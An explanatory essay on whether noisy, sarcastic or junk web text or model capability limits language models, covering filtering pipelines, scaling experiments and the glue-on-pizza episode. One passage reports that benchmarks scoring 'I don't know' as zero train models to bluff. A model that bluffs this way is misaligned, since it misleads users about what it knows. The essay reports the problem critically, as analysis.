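# Does data quality or model capability limit what AI models learn from noisy and sarcastic human text?

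## The question, and the kinds of bad example involved

Large language models are computer programs that learn to generate text from human writing, such as web pages, books, forum threads and scientific papers. Much of this writing is wrong in some way. People misremember dates, answer the wrong question, or jokingly say the opposite of what they mean. Developers and researchers disagree about how much such writing limits the models and what to do about it. Some would put the effort into cleaner text, others into more capable models that can cope with the text as it stands.

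The best-known case of a joke taken literally comes from Google Search. In May 2024 Google began showing all its US users "AI Overviews", short machine-written answers above the usual links. Some people who asked how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza got the suggestion to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an eleven-year-old Reddit post. According to another overview, reported in the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, geologists recommend eating one rock a day. That claim seems to have come from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

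The evidence suggests that the glue advice came from the search results, not from the model's training. 404 Media more or less blamed training, pointing to the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit for its content and calling the AI "poisoned". But an AI Overview takes two steps. The search engine finds pages that match the query, and a language model then summarises them. In *AI Overviews*, its explanation of the episode, Google wrote that the feature is "not simply generating an output based on training data", and it attributed the glue advice to sarcastic forum content among the search results. Google had an interest in that account, but later events support it. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, relayed a finding by The Verge that the glue answer had returned in June, this time citing a Business Insider article about the blunder. A search index can pick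 up a new article within hours, but a model would hardly have had time to learn from it in training.

So the glue answer shows a model misreading a page that the search engine had given it, and is not evidence that the model had learned from Reddit that glue belongs on pizza. Such misreadings have become rarer but still happen. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports a test by the startup Oumi on 4,326 searches, in which AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google disputes the test. The article also describes how a podcast host, Thomas Germain, published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists with himself at the top, and found Google repeating it as fact a day later.

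A better example of an error that probably did come in through training is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s, where a scanning program had joined words from neighbouring columns. A later mistranslation from Farsi put the phrase into some newer papers. The researchers gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly supplied the nonsense phrase, the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error was still there in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models had no retrieved page to misread, so the phrase came from what they had learned. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on.

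### Inaccurate, obtuse and ironic

"Bad data" covers several things that have little in common. Imagine a forum where people discuss a bridge that opened in 1932. One user writes that it opened in 1923. This example is *inaccurate*, because the statement is sincere but false. Another user asks when the bridge opened and gets the reply "It's open to bikes as well as cars." The reply is true but *obtuse*, because it misses the question. A third user writes "Wonderful bridge, only forty minutes to get across this morning." This is *ironic*, because the writer means that the bridge is dreadful, as any local would understand.

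Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, describe sarcasm and irony as language whose literal content diverges from the intended meaning. The words alone often don't show which meaning is intended. "Yeah, right" can be agreement or contempt. Sarcastic text can also be either factually accurate or false. To test how models read retrieved web text, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, had language models rewrite Wikipedia passages sarcastically in two versions, one that kept the facts and one that distorted them first. A filter that removed all sarcastic text would discard the accurate passages along with the false ones.

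### What training does with a joke

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. The model works through a vast body of text and, at each point, predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. For every prediction it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The *loss* measures how improbable it found the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token, given the text so far)

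*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example. An untrained model that gives every token a probability of 1/32,000 has a loss of about 10.4 on "jumps". If training raises the probability of "jumps" to one half, the loss drops to about 0.7. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal values that determine its predictions, to reduce the total loss over the text.

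*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that to reach the lowest possible loss, a model must give each next token a probability equal to the proportion of times it followed the same preceding text in the training data. Whether the text is true does not affect this calculation.

p(token, given context) = (times the context was followed by the token) ÷ (times the context occurred)

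Suppose ten forum threads contain the same question about sliding cheese, word for word, and nine of them continue with "less sauce" and one with "glue". The loss is lowest when the model gives "glue" a probability of 10%. If the model gave "glue" zero probability, its loss on the tenth thread would be infinite. In pretraining, then, a sarcastic post is an accurate record of how people write. It becomes a wrong label only if someone reads it literally, as an answer to the question.

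Real models do not reach this minimum. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a research family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, against counts from their training text, and found a nearly perfect match for about a fifth of a sample balanced by length and frequency. The match generally improved with size and with more training. Most questions that users ask never occurred in the training text in the same words, so there are no counts to match and the model has to generalise. It can also use the context around a question, such as the name of the forum, the tone of the thread and the earlier replies. A good enough predictor can learn to expect glue as the answer in joke threads and less sauce as the answer on recipe sites.

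A pretrained model continues text, which is of limited use to someone with a question. Developers therefore follow pretraining with *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good replies. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had been surprised that a little training on text that looks like conversation turns an "autocomplete" into an assistant and leaves its knowledge intact. The loss can be calculated as before, but the developer now offers each reply as the right thing to say. The reply is therefore a label in the ordinary sense, which makes *label noise*, wrong answers attached to training examples, possible. If a developer built a fine-tuning set by pairing each forum question with its most popular reply, the glue joke would change from a faithful record into a wrong answer,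 even though its text stayed the same. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a person or a program scores them, so a mistaken score has the same role as a wrong label.

A garbled request is different from a bad answer, because an example with a garbled question and a sound answer still teaches the model the sound answer. *Understanding how Language Models Learn Under Constrained or Noisy Settings* (Alajrami, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on garbled instructions often improved the resulting model.

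Errors also differ in how they are spread. A hundred web pages might give the year the bridge opened, with forty right and sixty wrong. If the sixty errors are typos and memory lapses, they scatter over dozens of years, no single wrong year appears more than a few times, and the correct year, 1932, remains by far the most likely continuation. These are *random errors*, which differ from case to case because nothing in the example predicts them. If the sixty pages all copied 1923 from the same faulty guidebook, 1923 becomes the most likely continuation. This is a *systematic error*, one that follows a rule or that many writers share, and a model can learn it like any other pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created both kinds from Wikipedia paragraphs. In one set, every name was replaced with a random name of the same type. In the other,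 "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo" throughout.

Even random errors can lead a model to answer wrongly. If it picks answers in proportion to its probabilities, it will still give a wrong year about 60% of the time, and it does better only if something makes it favor the most likely answer. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a systematic error, with the same three words every time. Irony is harder to classify as random or systematic. Sarcastic replies cluster in certain forums and under certain kinds of question, and a model can learn either the joke itself or the signs of a joke from that pattern.

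### What it means for data or capability to be the limit

The *binding constraint* on a model is the factor that would improve results most if it alone were improved. The numbers in this table are invented and show the share of factual questions that a model answers wrongly.

| | Noisy text | Clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 36% |
| Large model | 22% | 8% |

For the small model (top row), cleaning the noisy text removes 4 points of error, while switching to the large model removes 18, so capability is the main limit. For the large model (bottom row), cleaning removes 14 points, but whether data is the main limit also depends on how much a still larger model would help. If that model got 20% wrong on the noisy text, an improvement of only 2 points, then data would be the main limit. A researcher who had tested only small models could therefore disagree completely with one who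 had tested only large models, and both could be right about the models they tested.

Real models need not follow this pattern, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports the opposite. Its smallest models did better on filtered web text, while its larger ones, after enough training, did better on the unfiltered original. The definition also has a weakness, because it compares steps of different sizes, and nobody can say in general how much cleaning equals a doubling of the model. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) try to put the two on one scale with a formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of data and a measure of data quality. In their experiments, which added noise in controlled amounts, better data could make up for a considerably smaller model.

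Subramanyam and Chen predict loss, though, while the table reports wrong answers. Much of the argument over noisy data comes from treating these as the same result. A model *predicts text well* if it has a low loss on documents it has not seen, and it *answers correctly* if it gives true and relevant replies to questions. The model that assigns "glue" its 10% probability predicts the forum perfectly, but it will give a cook bad advice one time in ten.

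Clean text alone would not close that gap. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining can be expected to produce false answers even from error-free text, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They treat errors copied from the text ("garbage in, garbage out") and poor models as separate causes. Their example of a poor model is DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and gave the correct answer, one. If the two models learned from similar text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3 did not fail for lack of cleaner text.

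*Behaving well* is a third outcome, which includes following instructions, admitting ignorance and not misleading the user. A model with extensive knowledge can still do badly here. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so tuning a model to score well on them trains it to bluff. Correcting every date on the web would not fix this, because the problem comes from the scoring.

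Some researchers think cleaner text would improve models most. Karpathy told Patel that a random document from a pretraining set is "total garbage", and that models have to be so big largely to absorb it. Others think a large enough model, trained for long enough, learns despite the noise. As Mohri and colleagues put it, "the best data filter is no data filter". A third view is that the outcome depends on the pattern of the errors and on what training rewards. Krestnikov's experiments support this view, because the models mostly failed to prefer the right answer to a consistently wrong one.

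## The view that data quality is the limit

The case for cleaner data starts with the pretraining loss, which takes no account of truth, so the developer has to supply a preference for true sentences by choosing what the model reads. Junk also wastes resources, which was Karpathy's complaint about pretraining text. A model has a fixed number of parameters and its developer has a fixed budget, and whatever is used to predict spam and serial numbers can't be used to learn chemistry. Filtered text also produces a better model than raw text at any budget most developers can afford, though this might not hold at a much larger one.

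The practical argument has strong evidence, but the argument about truth has much less, because the usual filters barely check whether text is true.

### How a filtering pipeline works

Developers usually start from Common Crawl and shrink it with a series of *data filters*, which are rules or classifiers that decide which documents to keep for training. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), by Li, Fang and colleagues, is a well-documented example. It gives every participant the same pool of raw web text and the same training recipe, so differences between the finished models come from the choice of text. The pool holds 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

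The pipeline first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML, and the choice of extraction program affects how well the trained model performs. When Li and colleagues replaced the text that Common Crawl supplies with the output of a stricter extraction program, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tests rose from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

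The pipeline then applies simple rules. It drops documents that a language classifier rates as too unlikely to be in English, and a repetition rule drops those whose lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat too often. A stop-word rule keeps a document only if common words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur in it at least twice, which removes lists of part numbers but almost no English prose.

Deduplication then removes text that also appears elsewhere in the collection. DCLM uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of passages already seen, to find and drop repeats. Copies use up training time and encourage a model to memorize wording. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that, for the same amount of computing spent on repeats, a moderately large set of documents repeated a moderate number of times did more harm than a large set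 repeated a few times or a small set repeated very often.

The last step is a simple quality classifier that scores a document by its words and word pairs. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had passed the earlier rules. The other half were examples of good text: pairs of requests and replies of the kind developers use for fine-tuning, and high-scoring posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The pipeline keeps the 10% of documents that look most like the good examples.

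Mohri and colleagues ran the DCLM filters on a sample of about 670 million tokens and measured how much each one left:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English classifier alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| All the rules together | 13% |
| Rules, deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the full pool, and named the result DCLM-Baseline. This share may be lower than in the sample because a larger collection contains more copies of the same text.

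None of these steps checks facts. A page that gives 1923 as the year the bridge opened passes as easily as one that gives 1932, and so does a sarcastic answer in good English. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured several public pipelines and found that they select documents by format without checking whether the content is correct. Someone who wants cleaner data because models do not favor true statements over false ones would need a different kind of filter.

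### What developers gain from filtering

Even so, filtering improves results. Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. A model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier filtered dataset, scored 36.9 on the 22 tests, while one trained on text that had also passed the quality classifier scored 41.0. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes removing nearly 90% of Common Crawl's documents through rules and deduplication, so the gain of about four points came from selecting further within text that was already fairly clean.

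It is less clear what the classifier selects for. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the score was 35.7, lower than without any classifier. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most also made a smaller model worse, and human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking good training text. "Quality" in this research means whatever raises test scores. The examples that worked best were clear answers to questions, and many of the tests consist of questions. Li and colleagues checked for leaked test questions by removing overlaps with two of the tests, and the scores did not fall, but this does not rule out a benefit from similar style. Mohri and colleagues also cite work by Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier improved test scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. A filter can apparently help a model answer correctly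 without helping it predict good text, which is still a gain for a developer who wants correct answers.

Better data can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. A DCLM model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training with 6.6 times as much computing. The DCLM model was weaker at code and mathematics than the leading models of its size, which Li and colleagues attribute to their focus on language.

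A filter this strict may leave too little text for a large training run unless the text is reused. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues tested reuse in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. With some changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes through a heavily filtered dataset could produce a better model than one pass through a collection ten times larger, across compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, where they used a language model to judge the quality of the text. Small models performed better when trained on a selected tenth of a web dataset than on the whole of it, for the same number of training tokens.

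Mohri and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for very large computing budgets. They expect the unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool to overtake a version filtered by the RefinedWeb rules at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly ten million times the amount used to train the 7-billion-parameter DCLM model. With less text to start from, the crossover comes much earlier, so a developer working in a small language might reach it. The practical argument for filtering still holds for a developer of an English model who can draw on all of Common Crawl.

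Developers still filter heavily. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and had 38.7 billion left after the rules and the English classifier. Newer pipelines are still improving, in part by discarding less. *FLUX* (2026) describes one that removes bad lines from a page where DCLM would usually reject the whole page. It kept 9.7% more tokens than the DCLM rules and deduplication did, and a model with 530 million parameters scored higher after training on the result. Other reports are harder to interpret. In *CuraWeb* (2026), the average quality score of the text rises from 0.300 to 0.521 between deduplication and the end of the pipeline, but training on higher-scoring text does not guarantee a better model.

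In fine-tuning, recent gains from filtering look smaller. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares the results of fine-tuning the same pretrained model on three versions of one set of examples. The most strictly filtered version had 44.9% fewer examples than the barely filtered one and gave the best average over six tests. But it led the moderately filtered version by less than one point, 68.83 to 67.98, and did worse on mathematics. *CuratorKIT* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote the fine-tuning examples. Filtering improved the match between the fine-tuned model's answers and reference answers by 3.1% when a model with 1.7 billion parameters had written the examples, but by only 0.5% when a model with 8 billion had. Unfiltered examples from the larger model gave better results than filtered ones from the smaller. In that experiment, the main limit was the capability of the model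 that wrote the examples, which determined the quality of the data.

### Whether junk takes up room for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the argument about waste directly. They generated short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Almost all of these facts were random, so a model could not work them out and had to store them. From how well a trained model reproduced the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits of information it must hold:

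capacity ratio = (bits of knowledge stored) ÷ (number of parameters)

A model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2 bits per parameter. Across many sizes and designs, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

The researchers then added junk data to the training set. One eighth of the training tokens came from the biographies the model was supposed to learn, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of which appeared less than once on average during training. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long. The capacity ratio for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Each biography contains about 50 bits, so with the largest drop, a model with 100 million parameters would go from knowing about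 two million people to about 100,000.

The details suggest that junk slowed the learning of useful facts rather than filling up the model. The model learned next to nothing about the junk people because each one appeared too rarely in the training data, so their facts can't have taken up much of its storage. More training also made up for most of the loss. With junk in the data, capacity after 300 exposures to each useful fact was 3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk, but after 1,000 exposures it was only 1.3 times lower. That last run took 80 times as long as the clean one, so junk still matters to a developer with a fixed budget, though it wastes training time more than parameters.

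The kind of junk also made a difference. When the seven eighths came from repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the junk did not reduce how much the model learned of the useful facts. A model learns a repeated fact once and then has little more to adjust. By that logic, a joke that thousands of people copy should take up very little capacity, although the model may well learn it. A million different pointless remarks would take up much more.

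Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the loss without removing any text. They put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of each Wikipedia paragraph. With 100 encounters per fact, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 it disappeared. The model wasn't told what the marker meant, but learned during training that the text after it was useful. This supports the view that data preparation matters, but weakens the case for deleting text, since labeling the useful text gave most of the benefit of filtering.

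The junk in these experiments was random and useless, but none of it contradicted the useful biographies, so the experiments don't show what happens when half the sources give a person the wrong birthday. The models were also small and trained only on biographies.

### Training on viral posts

In the experiments with biographies, extra training made up for most of the harm. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* that some junk does lasting damage, even to a model that has already finished its training. They trained four such models further on posts from Twitter/X, then briefly fine-tuned them to follow instructions again.

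They defined junk in two ways. The first definition used length and engagement: junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. The second used content: a language model classified posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, clickbait, exaggerated claims or boasts about exotic holidays. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 76% of the time. Every set of posts had about 1.2 million tokens, so the amount of training was the same.

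The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In each pair, the first number is for models trained only on comparison posts and the second is for models trained only on junk.

| Model | Junk by engagement | Junk by content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 76.6 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 88.6 → 86.0 |
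| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 41.3 → 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 90.4 → 89.7 |

The paper's best-known result, the fall from 72.1 to 57.2, comes from the most sensitive of the four models. That model's score fell steadily as the share of junk rose, from 71.2 at 20% junk to 64.1 at 80%. When Xing and colleagues defined junk by content, the effect was much weaker, and mixing in 20% good posts removed it. This matters for the argument about truth because the other definition counted short, popular posts as junk even if they were accurate. Only the content definition took any account of false claims, and it grouped them with clickbait and bragging.

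The damage was hard to undo. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained Llama model on 50,000 ordinary instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but the model still scored 17.3 points below the original. Further training on clean web text helped even less.

In one breakdown of the junk-trained model's wrong answers to science questions, the model had skipped its reasoning altogether in 75% of cases and had made a factual error in 12%. It seems to have learned to answer at once from training on a million tokens of short posts. Shortness was only part of the reason for the decline. A model trained on posts chosen only for being short got 65.7% of the questions right, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on posts that were both short and popular. It is not clear why popularity should matter. The popular short posts were angrier and more negative than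 the comparison posts, but Xing and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline.

Additional checks by Xing and colleagues make the headline result look less dramatic. The original Llama model scored 77.2 before any of this training. After the same amount of further training on C4, a cleaned web dataset, it scored 66.6. So about half of the fall to 57.2 also happened with clean text, and probably comes more from disturbing a finished model than from junk. A test of finding information in long documents gives better evidence of harm from junk itself, since the model scored 90.3 after C4 and 71.0 after the viral posts. Even there, the effect depended on the training settings. When they made each parameter adjustment a tenth as large, the gap between junk and comparison posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

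The experiments also differ greatly from normal model development. Developers mix tweets with trillions of other tokens in pretraining, and few would train a finished model only on viral posts. No independent group appears to have repeated the work.

One of the checks gives some evidence on whether a more capable model would cope better. Xing and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same viral posts, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy had fallen from 47.5 to 41.6, so a model almost nine times as large lost nearly as much. But they did not train the large model on comparison posts, so some of its loss may again have come from the extra training rather than the junk.

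## The view that model capability is the limit

Xing and colleagues took already trained models and trained them further, almost entirely on viral posts. Researchers who see capability as the main limit, however, are usually thinking of pretraining, where jokes and mistakes are mixed in with everything else people write. A model that can tell jokes from sincere posts could learn what people say when joking without confusing it with what they say sincerely.

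Experiments support this view when the bad text is easy to recognize. Most of them used scrambled or random text, which is much easier to spot than sarcasm or a convincing falsehood.

### Why prediction might require a model of the writer

After the sarcastic forum post about the "wonderful bridge" that took forty minutes to cross, the next user is more likely to reply "Take the ferry" than "Glad you liked it". A model will predict this only if it somehow represents the first writer's annoyance. A model that treated the praise as sincere would have a high loss on the ferry reply.

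Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. For human text, Sutskever said, that reality includes people's thoughts and feelings. The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting someone's errors is harder than making them, and that the predictor need not be as prone to error. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that to predict a forum discussion, a model must simulate the participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles.

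In mathematical terms, the writer is an unknown that the model has to infer from the text so far:

p(next token, given text) = sum over possible writers of [p(writer, given text) × p(next token, given writer and text)]

A "writer" here means a kind of person with certain beliefs and intentions, such as a helpful cook or a joker. In the sliding-cheese example, where one thread in ten is a joke recommending glue, a model that can't tell joke threads from sincere ones assigns "glue" a probability of 10% in every thread. Suppose 80% of the joke threads contain a winking emoji, but only 5% of the sincere ones do. A model that learns this cue should assign "glue" 64% in threads with the emoji and about 2% in threads without it, which reduces its average loss on the answer from 0.33 to 0.18. Both models assign "glue" an average probability of 10% across all threads, but the second model's probability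 falls mostly in the joke threads. Weaker cues reduce the loss by less, and a larger model can learn more of them.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a model would infer the type of author behind a text without being told to. He generated a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author and had no label giving the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type 98% of the time from the model's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for A-type articles, the model generated A-type statements 89% of the time. The model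 had learned which statements go together, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the model came to track the reviewer's sentiment, and it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. For sarcasm, Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who studied a more recent model and found a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model processes text in which people are sarcastic. When Templeton and colleagues activated this pattern artificially, the assistant became sarcastic. So at least some models represent sarcasm internally, although this doesn't show how often they catch a deadpan joke.

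The argument has a gap, because the loss determines only what training rewards. A model with limited capacity will learn whatever reduces the loss most for the capacity it uses, and working out what each forum user was thinking may take too much capacity for the improvement it brings. Random slips are nearly unpredictable for any model. Common misconceptions are predictable, but the easiest way to predict them may be to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind them. Andreas claims only that models "sometimes" infer approximate and partial versions of a writer's beliefs and intentions.

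### Filters that stop helping

If larger models can keep good and bad text apart, filtering should matter less for them. Strict filtering can also backfire. An early study, Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that the filter's score was only a proxy for quality, so selecting too strongly for high scores eventually favored something other than quality.

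Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found another reason in models that match images to captions. They trained one model on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and another on only the best-matching tenth, selected by a popular filter. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model with filtered data was 7.5 points more accurate than the other, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model with unfiltered data overtook it. By then the first model had seen each of its pairs more than thirty times and was learning little more from them, while the other was still learning from pairs that were worse but repeated less often. Goyal and colleagues concluded that a developer can't choose a filter without knowing how much computing power will be used for training. With the least computing power they tested, keeping the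 top 10–20% of pairs worked best. With the most, the best filter was the loosest in that comparison, which kept 40%.

Mohri and colleagues took this to its extreme with language models, asking whether any filter would still help a developer with unlimited computing power. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on other text after any amount of training. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and allowed many passes over the same text.

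The main experiment used the sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it, which ranged from the English classifier alone to the full DCLM pipeline. The researchers measured the loss on C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of machine-written texts. All three are cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so the comparison should, if anything, have favored the filtered versions.

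Filtering was clearly better for the 15-million-parameter model. The four looser filters stayed ahead even after 100 billion tokens of training, about 150 passes through the unfiltered sample, and their lead showed no sign of disappearing. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

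The strictest filter may have left too little text for a fair test, only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. Large, well-trained models still did better with the unfiltered sample.

The result shows that the pages that developers normally filter out helped a large model more than another reading of the good ones. It does not mean that a page of spam is as useful as a page of an encyclopedia. The unfiltered sample contains all the pages that the filters would keep, plus many others, while a model trained on a filtered version has to reread the same pages far more often. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from variety, as in the experiments with captions.

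### How far away the crossover is

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, and the advantage of filtering lasts longer with more text. Mohri and colleagues measured how many passes a 1-billion-parameter model needed before the unfiltered text beat the RefinedWeb rules:

| Size of unfiltered sample | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 |

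An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossover on the smallest sample but not on the largest. A developer with more text therefore needs a larger model before it makes sense to drop the filter.

By extending these trends, Mohri and colleagues projected a crossover for the full pool near 10^30 arithmetic operations. They got similar results whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the text. The projected crossover is about 2,000 times the best estimate they give for the largest current pretraining runs, 5 × 10^26 operations, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

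Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so these budgets imply very large models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about forty passes through the pool. With only four passes, the same budget would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The projection extrapolates a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. The researchers did not make this projection for the full DCLM pipeline, which includes a quality classifier.

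### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample to see what a model does with obviously bad text, which the filtering experiments don't show. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took web pages from outside the sample and shuffled the words within each page.

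Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model at every dose. In larger models, the harm from random strings shrank toward zero, and a small dose even seemed to help slightly, for unclear reasons. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens, except at the largest dose, where shuffled pages outnumbered intact ones by eight to one. Mohri and colleagues expect the model trained on the largest dose to catch up with more training. They suggest that a shuffled page still contains some information. For example, "France" and "Paris" still occur together when "The capital of France is Paris" is scrambled.

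If a model can't tell which text is noisy, its loss on clean text can rise even when it has learned the clean text well. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on text in which random tokens had replaced up to half of the correct ones. They trained longer on noisier text so that every model saw the same amount of correct text. With half the tokens wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Most of this rise can be explained by the model expecting random tokens, rather than by a failure to learn. A model that had learned the clean text equally well, but expected a random token half the time, would give each correct token about half its former probability. That would add about log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, and the actual rise was 0.72. If such a model always picked its most likely token, it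 would probably write about as well as before.

In that experiment nothing marked a random token in advance. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, made the noise easier to recognize by adding whole sequences of random tokens. They trained GPT-2 models of the same size on the same web text. Noise that made up 5% of the data raised the loss on clean text by only 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. The calculation above would give a rise of about 8% at 20% noise if the model couldn't predict where the noise would appear. But after a few random tokens a model can predict that more will follow, so it doesn't need to assign them much probability in the middle of a normal sentence.

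Ru and colleagues give a more formal version of this explanation, which assumes that gibberish and clean text never begin in the same way. They point out that it would also explain why one model can learn many languages. French text would be noise to a model learning English if the words did not identify the language.

### The rank argument

Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why size should help. They replace the language model with a much simpler one that multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix has a *rank*, r, which is the number of independent patterns it can hold. The data comes from several tasks, each with its own pattern, and the inputs of different tasks have nothing in common, so it is always possible to tell which task an example belongs to. The lowest average error that the model can reach is then:

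lowest error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ) + noise

Here ρ is the number of independent patterns in the data, and σ(1), σ(2) and so on are their strengths, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if it occurs more often or has a larger effect on the output. The model learns the r strongest patterns, and each pattern it has no room for adds to its error. If r is at least ρ, all the σ terms disappear and only the unpredictable noise is left.

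Suppose the data has a junk pattern with σ² = 9 and two useful ones with σ² = 4 and σ² = 1. A rank-1 model learns only the junk. A rank-2 model learns the junk and the stronger useful pattern, so a filter that removed the junk would make room for the weaker one. A rank-3 model learns all three and gains nothing from the filter. Mohri and colleagues add that ordinary training methods will find the best solution if the rank is high enough.

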